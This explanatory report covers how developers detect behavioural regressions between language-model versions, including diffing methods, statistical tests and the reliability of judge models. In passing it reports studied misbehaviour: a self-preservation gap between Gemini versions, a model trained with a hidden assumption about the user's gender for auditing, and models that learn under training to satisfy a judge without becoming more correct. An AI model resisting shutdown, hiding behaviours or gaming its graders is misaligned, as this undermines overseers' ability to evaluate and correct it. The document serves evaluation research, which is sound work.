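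The number of confirmed differences also depends on which model does the blind scoring. Pope and colleagues reran everything with two other models in place of Qwen3-Next. For unlearning, the total over the three banks fell from about ten confirmed differences to one with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two with GPT-5-nano. For knowledge editing, it fell by roughly half. Distillation ranked as the largest change and unlearning as the smallest with all three models, so the counts are reasonable for ranking modifications by size. The absolute counts are less reliable, especially near zero.

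### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of producing the descriptions, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the method based on language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences within each pair of replies, software then groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group in a sentence. The method drops a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same version.

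The other method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a punctuation habit. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the replies, and the method selects the features that are active far more often on one version's replies than on the other's. Gemini then describes these features. Because the autoencoder works on Llama's internal activity, a tester needs only the text that the two versions produce.

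Kempf and colleagues then checked each description on 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, a judge decided whether the described behaviour was stronger in one reply, stronger in the other, or absent. They summarise the verdicts with two measures:

frequency = pairs in which the judge picks a reply ÷ all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the judge picks the predicted version ÷ pairs in which the judge picks a reply

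An earlier measure combined how often a behaviour appears with how consistently it comes from the predicted version. It gave the same score to a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always comes from the predicted version as to one that appears in every pair and comes from the predicted version 55% of the time. The first could be a serious regression on one kind of request, while the second is a slight change in the model's general behaviour.

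High accuracy can rest on little evidence when the frequency is low. At a frequency of 4%, 500 prompts give only 20 informative pairs. If the description were useless, the judge would still pick the predicted version in at least 15 of the 20 about 2% of the time. That would be convincing for a single description, but the autoencoder method produces 40. With a Bonferroni correction, the judge would need to be right in at least 18 of the 20. Kempf and colleagues compare descriptions by frequency and accuracy without such a correction, so their rarer findings need a separate check.

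Kempf and colleagues carried out such a check on the stable and preview releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found more tables in the preview. A direct search of the replies for table markup showed a rise of 13.2 percentage points, close to the judge's estimate of 11.4% for the frequency of the difference. This supports the measure for differences that are plainly visible in the text. Mathematical notation also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1% of replies. They had no comparable count for the claim that the stable version was more conversational.

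The two methods were about equally accurate but described the same change differently. The language-model method reported that the preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe characters and hyphens, which are used to build such tables. The description in terms of tables is easier to act on but harder to verify. Only the autoencoder method reported the mathematical notation directly.

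### Letting an agent choose the prompts

A fixed bank of prompts can reveal only the changes that those prompts provoke. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an investigator model that writes its own prompts instead. It sends a prompt to both model versions, receives up to five replies from each, and decides what to try next. After at most ten rounds, it must report a difference with evidence or say that it found none. Google DeepMind ran the investigator 50 times for each pair of versions, each time from a different starting prompt, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the most interesting findings.

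Many of these differences were too specific for anyone to have written a test for them. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's sex and name. Gemini 3 Flash was also better at writing to an exact word count. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. Each difference should appear in a specific situation, so a developer can check for it with a few dozen prompts.

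It is harder to establish how often such an investigator is wrong. Google DeepMind instructed it to assume that the two models were identical until the evidence was strong, and then gave it two copies of the same model, so that any reported difference would be false. The rate of false reports was low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same check to a short list of named tendencies, such as accepting human oversight: two samples from one model should give the same reading within the instrument's stated margin of error. Any developer can easily run this check before comparing two versions, but it doesn't cover exaggeration. When two models do differ, an investigator may see a tendency in five replies and report it as the model's general behavior.

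In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the patterns reported in searches of single models fail to hold up. One of their tasks was to find dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English. They tried five search methods without statistical tests, ranging from asking the model about its own habits to using an agent that keeps a research log. They retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates between 0.4 and nearly 1. The rates may be higher or lower when two versions are compared, but these figures are a good reason to test an investigator's report on fresh data before accepting it.

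Madras and colleagues then reserved half of the queries for testing and applied a correction that targeted a false discovery rate of 10%. The rate fell to about 10%, but the number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average for the same total number of queries. A developer looking for regressions may reasonably prefer the longer, less reliable list if someone retests the alarming items before acting on them.

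The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries. It replaces p-values with *e-values*, which work like the winnings from a bet. A bettor starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that there is no pattern. If there is none, the bettor should not expect to gain, so a large sum is evidence of a pattern. DISCO can multiply the results of successive rounds together, so it can return to a promising pattern and add to the evidence.

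The older version of this procedure requires the developer to fix the maximum number of patterns in advance. With a target of 10% and a maximum of 20 patterns, a single discovery needs an e-value of 200, even if the search tests only ten. DISCO uses the number actually tested, which would lower the requirement to about 100. The tradeoff is that it stops querying a pattern once the evidence reaches a ceiling or after a set number of rounds. In its standard form, the part that chooses the next pattern also receives only a coarse summary of the results so far, because a choice based on the full results could undermine the guarantee. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same guarantee. A confirmed pattern may still depend on how the search phrased its prompts, which Madras and colleagues leave to later work.

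### Looking beneath the replies

Some changes barely show in ordinary replies. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), which can shift even when the chosen words stay the same. These shifts can reveal what fine-tuning has changed, even on text unrelated to the changed behaviour. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, but outside testers often see only text. Kempf and colleagues tried a related method that looks for the points where two models differ most, and it mainly found differences in formatting.

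Anthropic used a tool to compare the internal features of open models from different makers and find features that only one of them has. In Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, the tool found a feature associated with alignment to the Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Suppressing a feature gives better evidence of what causes a behavior than comparing two sets of replies does. But one comparison can produce thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not yet applied the tool to frontier models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a similar problem with earlier comparisons between fine-tuned models and their originals, which fail to isolate the unusual changes that an auditor wants to find.

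### Which differences are regressions?

A confirmed difference between versions is a regression only if someone judges it to be worse. That judgment can be hard, as with the change in Gemini's use of helplines. A novelist asking about weapons may prefer a response without an irrelevant helpline number, but a user in distress who has not mentioned self-harm may lose a useful one. Other differences need no judgment, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro preferring different fast algorithms for computing Fibonacci numbers.

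Kempf and colleagues had three models rate how interesting each description would be if it were true. Such ratings help a developer decide what to read first, but a surprising change can be harmless, and a dull one can cause problems, as when formatting marks stopped GPT-4's code from running. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* measures only whether behaviour has changed, not whether it is better or worse. It argues that a judge's blind spots cancel out when the same judge rates both versions, though Li's work with coding agents showed that they may not.

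Whoever judges whether a difference is harmful needs to know who uses the model and for what. If a difference looks harmful, the developer can define it as a named target behaviour and generate scenarios to test for it. The developer then has an estimate of D on a stated range of inputs instead of a general statement about two sets of replies.

### Differences that remain unfound

None of these methods shows how many changes it missed. Madras and colleagues point out that there is usually no list of the real patterns in a large model's behaviour to measure sensitivity against, so they count confirmed discoveries instead. This count shows which of two methods finds more, but both may miss the same large set of changes.

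These methods are likely to miss several kinds of change. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 1,000, and a single appearance is not enough to identify a recurring difference. Pope and colleagues limited replies to 112 tokens (fewer than a hundred words) and tested one exchange at a time, so they could not have detected a model giving in after several turns. Their test also requires the description to assign each behaviour to the correct version. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 sometimes wrote an ambiguous or reversed description, so the pipeline discarded a difference that might have been real.

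An investigator can also miss subtle changes when there are more conspicuous ones to report. Google DeepMind gave its investigator the model that Kempf and colleagues had used, which was trained to assume silently that the user is a woman. The investigator could write any prompt, including a question about what to wear to a wedding, but it reported shorter replies, plainer formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI. The differences that Google DeepMind spot-checked seemed to be real, but none of the findings concerned the user's gender.

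## When is a measured difference more than noise?

Two runs of the same generated test on the same model rarely produce the same behaviour rate. Before treating a difference between versions as a regression, a developer needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. Suppose the incumbent flatters the user in 4% of all the scenarios a generator might write, and the candidate in 7%, so D is +3 points. The developer doesn't know these true rates and estimates them by running 100 scenarios on each version.

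The *standard error* of the measured difference is roughly its typical distance from the true difference. If each version gets its own n scenarios, and the true rates are p₁ and p₂, then

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

With 100 scenarios per version, the standard error is about 3.2 points, slightly more than the true difference. The conventional test flags a regression when the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time if the versions are equally good. Here that threshold is about 6.3 points, and only about 15% of comparisons would reach it. In about one comparison in seven, the candidate would appear to flatter less than the incumbent even though it actually flatters more.

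The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its *power*. Developers commonly aim for 80%, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so detecting a rise from 4% to 7% with 80% power takes about 900 scenarios per version. For Bloom's published results, Gupta and colleagues ran 300 conversations per model and behaviour. That was easily enough to detect the 80-point gap in self-preservation between the two Gemini versions, but it would detect the rise from 4% to 7% only slightly more than a third of the time.

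A test that finds no change may have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore reports each finding of "no change" with a bound on the change that could have gone undetected, taken from the 90% confidence interval. If the developer measured 4% and 7% on 100 scenarios each, that interval would run from −2.3 to +8.3 points, so a rise of eight points would remain possible. Such bounds would help readers of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports that the share of acceptable replies to difficult prompts about extremism fell from 100% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 92.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI states that most of the regressions in that table are not statistically significant, but the table gives no numbers of prompts or margins of error, so readers cannot tell how large a regression remains possible.

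### Where the variation comes from

The tested model samples its answers, so it may flatter on one attempt and not on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test in which a small Llama model answered each harmful request 20 times under different random settings. A single answer matched the majority verdict for only 92.5% of the requests. The choice of scenarios adds variation too, because the generator could have written another 100 that were harder to resist. In a conversation, the simulated user's messages also vary between runs. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scores varied little where the behaviour nearly always or nearly never appeared, but varied a lot for the scenarios in between. The judge may also score the same transcript differently a second time. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did so, while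 GPT-5 often did.

Repeating each scenario averages out the randomness in the model and the simulated user, but not the randomness in which scenarios the generator wrote. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that sampling K answers to each question divides the variance (the square of the standard error) due to answer sampling by K, but leaves the variance due to the choice of questions unchanged. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

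Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that had answered a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time would always answer it correctly. The test then measures a different behaviour, and the model's accuracy may vary more from question to question. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeating the questions cannot remove.

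Adding scenarios does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions, because these stay the same throughout a test. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors that ignore such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in tests of safety and political ideology. Some of this error cancels when the same judge scores both versions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the judge's inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. More questions would therefore have helped more than a better judge. But that estimate came from one judge scoring the same replies twice, so it does not cover disagreement between judges.

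### Testing the incumbent against itself

A *null comparison* measures how often the whole procedure raises false alarms. The developer runs the incumbent twice, treats the second run as if it came from a candidate, and applies the usual test. Any alarm must be false because both runs come from the same model. If the standard errors are right, about 5% of these comparisons will raise an alarm.

In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) took the logs of a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users, split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times, and compared the halves on seven measures, such as failed replies and repeated requests. A test that counted every exchange as an independent observation raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Seven independent tests with correct standard errors would have done so in about 30%. The rate was higher because exchanges with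 the same person resemble one another, so a few heavy users could shift the results for a whole half. Ren and Ahn then calculated the standard errors by user and used half of the splits to set the alarm thresholds. In the remaining splits, the false alarm rate was 4.5%. The corrected test is less sensitive than the old one seemed to be. By planting defects in the logs, they estimated that it would usually detect a rise of 3.2 points in failed replies, but would need a rise of 18 points to detect a change in repeated requests.

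In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 40 versions and configurations of two small models each answered the same questions twice. On questions about self-interest, two of the 40 confidence intervals for the difference between the two runs wrongly excluded zero, which matches the expected 5%. But that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to 17%, so confirming a rate near 5% takes hundreds of null comparisons. Random splits of stored results, which Ren and Ahn used, can provide these comparisons without running the models again.

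A null comparison captures only the noise that differs between its two runs, so if the incumbent and the candidate will run on different days or machines, the two null runs should too. In the same study, readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers, as much as the regression in the flattery example. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran an unchanged Llama model on about 25,000 questions at temperature zero, and rounding errors flipped 1.3% of the answers between right and wrong. Changing the serving software, the number of chips or the type of chip flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of these runs, because the flips went both ways. Any update will therefore probably produce a few negative flips, even if it leaves the model unchanged.

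OpenAI uses a similar check to measure how much a test environment differs from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations and compared the resulting rates with those in production. Since the model is the same, a difference suggests an effect of the environment. OpenAI reports such differences in the GPT-5.5 card and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

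### Giving both versions the same prompts

Suppose that the developer now runs both versions on the same 1,000 prompts and counts flattery as a failure.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 910 | 50 |
| Incumbent fails | 20 | 20 |

The incumbent fails 40 prompts and the candidate 70, so the measured rates are 4% and 7%. If the developer ignores that both versions answered the same prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.02 points. The difference divided by its standard error, called *z*, is then 2.9. Two equally good versions would produce a *z* at least this large, in either direction, about once in 300 tests.

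McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 70 prompts on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and about 35 should go each way. Then

z = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6,

which would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tests.

Pairing gives stronger evidence from the same data because some prompts are hard for both versions. If failures were unrelated, the versions would share about three of them and pairing would bring no gain, but here they share 20. A sample with many hard prompts by chance raises both failure rates together. Subtracting one rate from the other removes most of that shared rise, but the unpaired formula still counts it as noise. In this example, pairing cuts the variance by a third, so about 600 shared prompts give as much statistical power as 900 per version would without pairing.

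Pairing works especially well together with repeated answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. It was 11 points without pairing or repetition, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both. Pairing removes the noise from problem difficulty that both models share, and repetition reduces the randomness of the answers, which was usually the larger part of the remaining noise.

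Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided exact McNemar's test, which checks only for losses in accuracy. With about 20,000 questions, it detected a 0.3-point drop in the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after a change that stored part of the model's working memory at lower precision. Their results for a smaller Llama model also show why the direction of flips between right and wrong answers matters more than their number. One compressed version flipped 8.7% of the answers with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain.

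### Variants of one scenario

All these calculations assume 1,000 independent prompts. Suppose instead that the generator wrote 200 scenarios and four variations on each, as Bloom does at a low diversity setting. If the candidate flatters a user who asks about a poem, it will probably also flatter one who asks about a slightly different poem, so the second result adds little information. The variance grows by a factor of

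1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, here the differences between the two versions. With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, and z falls from 3.6 to 2.1, barely enough for an alarm. With a correlation of 1, the 1,000 prompts are worth only 200, and z falls to 1.6.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which let the developer account for the correlation without having to guess it. They add to the usual variance a term for every pair of results from the same group. If results within a group tend to deviate in the same direction, these terms are positive and the standard error grows. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice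 as large.

Another way to make the correction is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases. To estimate the error, it repeatedly draws 30 questions at random, allowing repeats, and takes all six paraphrases of each. A drift had to be at least about 3 points to be detected 80% of the time in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and at least 8 to 11 points in a model that gave it about 63% of the time. Adding paraphrases would have helped much less than adding questions. Neither correction is dependable with very few groups, so a suite of 50 conversations built from ten ideas is a weak basis for any claim about a small difference.

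### Behaviours too rare to count

If n independent scenarios produce no case of a behaviour, its true rate may still be as high as about 3/n. With a true rate of p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this "rule of three", which it credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to safety tests. If 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%.

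Two versions can both pass a test without a single failure and still have different failure rates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models that typically produce no failures in 2,000 attempts, either before or after fine-tuning on secure code, so counting failures directly cannot show whether the fine-tuning helped. Even when a few failures appear, comparing their rates takes very large samples. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue recent coding sessions and found misalignment at the second-highest level of severity in 0.01% of cases for both. Without pairing the two versions' results case by case, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 cases per version.

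Some methods need fewer tests to measure a rare failure. The ALE method makes the failure more common by reversing the effect of fine-tuning on the model's word probabilities, measures how often it then occurs, and extrapolates back to the normal model. This requires access to those probabilities, and the trend must continue to hold where nobody can check it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses *importance sampling*, which tests failure-prone inputs more often and gives their results less weight to compensate. On one family of school mathematics problems, it distinguished a failure rate of 0.025% from one of 0.061%. How much this reduces the number of tests depends on how well the tester can predict where failures will occur, and a candidate may fail on inputs where the incumbent never did.

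### Prompts chosen for their results

Developers often build regression tests from the incumbent's past results, which can make two identical models look different. Suppose each model fails any prompt 10% of the time, at random. The developer runs 1,000 prompts on the incumbent once and keeps the 900 it passed, so that every failure by the candidate will look like a negative flip. The candidate then fails about 90 of them. The incumbent has a perfect record only because the developer discarded its failures, and it would also fail about 90 on a second run. If the developer instead keeps the 100 prompts that the incumbent failed, the candidate passes about 90 and appears to have fixed nearly everything.

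Rerunning the incumbent on the chosen prompts removes this illusion, but the comparison is still biased if the versions have different weaknesses. The incumbent is truly weak on many of the prompts it failed, so a candidate with just as many weaknesses on other prompts will look better on these. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and reports that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct. OpenAI notes that these conversations are not representative. They are useful for checking whether known faults persist, but they probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use and are poorly suited to finding faults that only the new model has.

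Scores also move towards the middle after real model updates. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 answer each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. The newer version was 1.6 points more accurate overall. Among the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least eight times out of ten, all 105 changes that Cacioli classed as reliable were declines, while among those it had answered correctly at most twice, all 163 were improvements. This is partly inevitable, because a score near the top has little room to rise. But the update also had real effects. Accuracy fell in physics and rose in economics, law and psychology, whereas a general movement towards the middle would not affect one subject differently from the others.

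Cacioli's standard for a reliable change is lenient. For these two models, a shift of two answers in ten meets it, and a model that answers a question correctly half the time will shift by at least that much in about half of all repeat runs. Even so, a quarter of the 329 questions that flipped when each version answered once at temperature zero did not meet the standard.

Kübler and colleagues suggest selecting prompts by how much their results vary. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of the 12,032 questions but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. The method suits small changes like these. After new training, however, a candidate may start to fail prompts that the incumbent always handled well, which this method discards.

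Selecting the candidate by its test score has a similar effect. Suppose a developer saves ten versions during training, all with a true flattery rate of 7%, and tests each on 100 scenarios. The best will show a rate of about 3.4% on average, which looks better than the incumbent's 4%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this inflation in systems that repeatedly generate rewrites and keep the highest-scoring one, and found it was about as large as expected from the noise in the scores. The chosen version needs another test on scenarios that were not used to choose it.

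### What an alarm means

Even when the false-alarm rate is 5%, far more than 5% of alarms can be false. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 behaviours over many releases, and 100 of them have regressed. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the regressions. They also raise false alarms for 45 of the 900 unchanged behaviours, so 64% of the 125 alarms are real. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives the same calculation for scientific hypotheses and shows that the share falls to 40% if the power is only 30%. With 100 scenarios per version and regressions the size of the one in the flattery example, the power is 15%, and only one alarm in four is real. These figures count significant differences in either direction as alarms. Counting only changes for the worse halves the false alarms, which raises the share of real alarms at 80% power from 64% to 78%.

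Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, concluded that researchers should require a p-value of 0.001 or less to keep false discoveries below 5%. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* objects that this recommendation assumes few of the tested effects are real. If 55% are real, the usual threshold of 0.05 keeps false discoveries to 5%. Developers do not know what share of the effects they test for in model updates are real, but it should be higher when they test behaviours that a training change could plausibly have affected than when they run a long fixed list of tests after every minor update.

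After an alarm, running a second test on new scenarios is usually better than debating the threshold. Of the 80 real regressions, about 64 would raise an alarm again, compared with about two of the 45 false ones, so 97% of the repeated alarms would be real. However, 36 of the original 100 regressions would now go undetected, unless the developer also investigates the alarms that did not repeat. The calculation assumes that the false alarms were due to chance. If the judge is harsher on the candidate's style than on the incumbent's, the second test will repeat the mistake.

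## Does the score measure the behaviour it is named after?

Repeating a test also repeats any error in its judge or scenarios. A test of flattery can therefore show the same difference between two versions every time and still measure something else, such as a warmer tone. To rule this out, a developer has to compare the judge with human readers, work out how the judge's mistakes affect the comparison between versions, and check how much the result depends on the models that wrote and acted out the scenarios.

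### How closely the judge agrees with people

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score the same transcripts. They compared each model's scores with the hand labels using *Spearman correlation*, which measures how similarly two scorers rank a set of items (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Anthropic also reports 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The comparison favours the two Claude models, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions to correct mistakes those two made.

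The rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.86 across 40 transcripts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.93. That is precise enough to tell a good judge from a poor one. But the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show that the judge recognises any particular one. Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did could still have a correlation of 1, while pushing many transcripts over Bloom's threshold of 7.

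Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most often at the low and high ends. The few serious disagreements involved jargon-heavy transcripts or borderline behaviour. They found no systematic error in these disagreements, but so few cases would rarely reveal one. If 20 of the 40 transcripts contained the target behaviour and the judge caught all 20, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86%. A regression test also needs separate estimates of the judge's accuracy on the incumbent's and the candidate's transcripts, which a sample mixed from many models and behaviours does not provide.

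Human labels also contain errors. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, a panel of three judge models agreed with parents' verdicts at a *kappa* of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The parents agreed with one another at 0.52. A judge model that disagrees with one person on such questions is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### What scoring errors do to a difference

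Let p be the true behaviour rate. The judge correctly flags a share of the transcripts that contain the behaviour (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share of the others (1 minus its specificity). Adding the two gives

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, subtracting one measured rate from the other leaves

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × D.

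If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the measured difference between versions is 0.85 times the true one, so a true rise in flattery from 4% to 7% appears as a rise of 2.55 points. Because the measured rise is smaller and false flags add noise, detecting it 80% of the time takes about 2,100 separate scenarios per version, compared with 900 for a perfect judge.

In the table, sensitivity is 90% for both versions and specificity is 95% on the incumbent's transcripts. Only the specificity on the candidate's transcripts varies.

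| True rates, incumbent and candidate | Specificity on candidate | Measured rates | Measured difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 7% | 95% | 8.40% and 10.95% | +2.55 |
| 4% and 4% | 92% | 8.40% and 11.28% | +2.88 |
| 4% and 7% | 98% | 8.40% and 8.16% | −0.24 |

If the judge loses three points of specificity, the test shows a false regression, and if it gains three points, the test hides a real one. Specificity matters this much because the behaviour is uncommon. At a true rate of 4%, 96 of every 100 transcripts are harmless and could be wrongly flagged, and more than half of the incumbent's flags are false. Losing three points of sensitivity would change the measured rate by only 0.12 points. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, by contrast, about two-thirds of the replies had the target behaviour, so a small loss of sensitivity reversed the result.

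Crayton tested whether the scorer's error rates differed between six ways of prompting the same models about invented cities, films and scientists. The scorer with the high overall F1 wrongly flagged one of 38 clean responses (2.6%) under one prompt and seven of 21 (33.3%) under another. With so few responses, a joint test could not exclude equal error rates for all six prompts. There is firmer evidence that the scorer exaggerated one difference, which was 9.3 points by its labels and 2.3 by those of a more careful model. The confidence interval for this 7-point exaggeration, from 1.3 to 12.8 points, excludes zero. Two other differences had the same direction under both sets of labels. No person labelled any of these responses, so the errors are relative to the more careful model.

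### Why a judge may treat the candidate differently

An update often changes a model's style, and judges are much less accurate on some kinds of reply than on others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with basic instructions were right about 98% of the time on fairly clear items but only 62% of the time on ambiguous ones. If the candidate hedges more, or mixes a warning with agreement, more of its replies may be ambiguous. This could raise or lower its measured rate, depending on the judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the worst cases, so its missing scores were not random.

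Evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. A Llama judge and two others favoured the padded answer, a Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a negligible length bias in all 21 judges it tested, far below what studies from 2023 had reported. Both papers mostly concern which answer a judge prefers, so their findings may not apply to a judge looking for flattery, where a longer reply contains more sentences that might count. A developer can check for length bias by comparing the judge with human readers on short and long transcripts separately.

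A judge's bias towards models from its own family is hard to measure, because the judge may prefer their replies simply for being better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families choose between replies from each pair of families, 9,312 times in all. No model judged its own replies. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's replies were stronger. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same replies. Every family received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

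Much of this advantage may come from familiarity. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused the effect. A candidate from another developer might get the same advantage if it was trained on the judge's outputs.

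Other researchers doubt that judges favour texts because they wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard. It proposes counting self-preference only to the extent that the judge chooses its own wrong answers more often than equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten recent judges. Before controls, Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher than others' and a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared with controls. Labels saying who wrote a text did bias the judges, which is a reason to hide from the judge which version wrote the text.

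A judge's bias towards models from its own family is probably less of a problem in a regression test than in a comparison of models from different developers. The incumbent and the candidate usually belong to the same family, so a related judge is likely to favour both, and much of the bias cancels out.

Training against a similar judge is a greater danger, because it can affect the candidate alone. Developers often use a model's verdicts as the reward in training, and the trained model can learn to satisfy the judge without improving. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma model this way on school mathematics. In one run the judge's pass rate rose from 65% to 81%, while the share of correct answers went from 24.2% to 23.4%. A developer using that judge to compare the model before and after training would have reported a 16-point improvement. Using another judge would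 not have solved the problem, because a Qwen model not used in the training accepted 34.5% of the wrong answers before training and 61.7% afterwards. The inflation appeared in three of five runs.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same divergence with small Qwen judges: their scores kept rising during training while those of a stronger judge eventually fell. The drop was smaller when the training judge reasoned before scoring. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's accuracy declined steadily under ordinary training but stayed stable when a second model argued against the first. If a candidate learned through such training to make flattery look like honest praise, the judge would miss more of it, and the test would understate the regression or fail to show it. Before choosing a judge for the test, the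 developer should therefore find out which judges supplied rewards during the candidate's training.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

If a developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample labelled by people. It also widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. For a judge with 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity and a measured rate of 30%, it takes about 200 labels to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points, even if the judge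 scores an unlimited number of transcripts. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbot answers, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one made from the same number of human labels alone.

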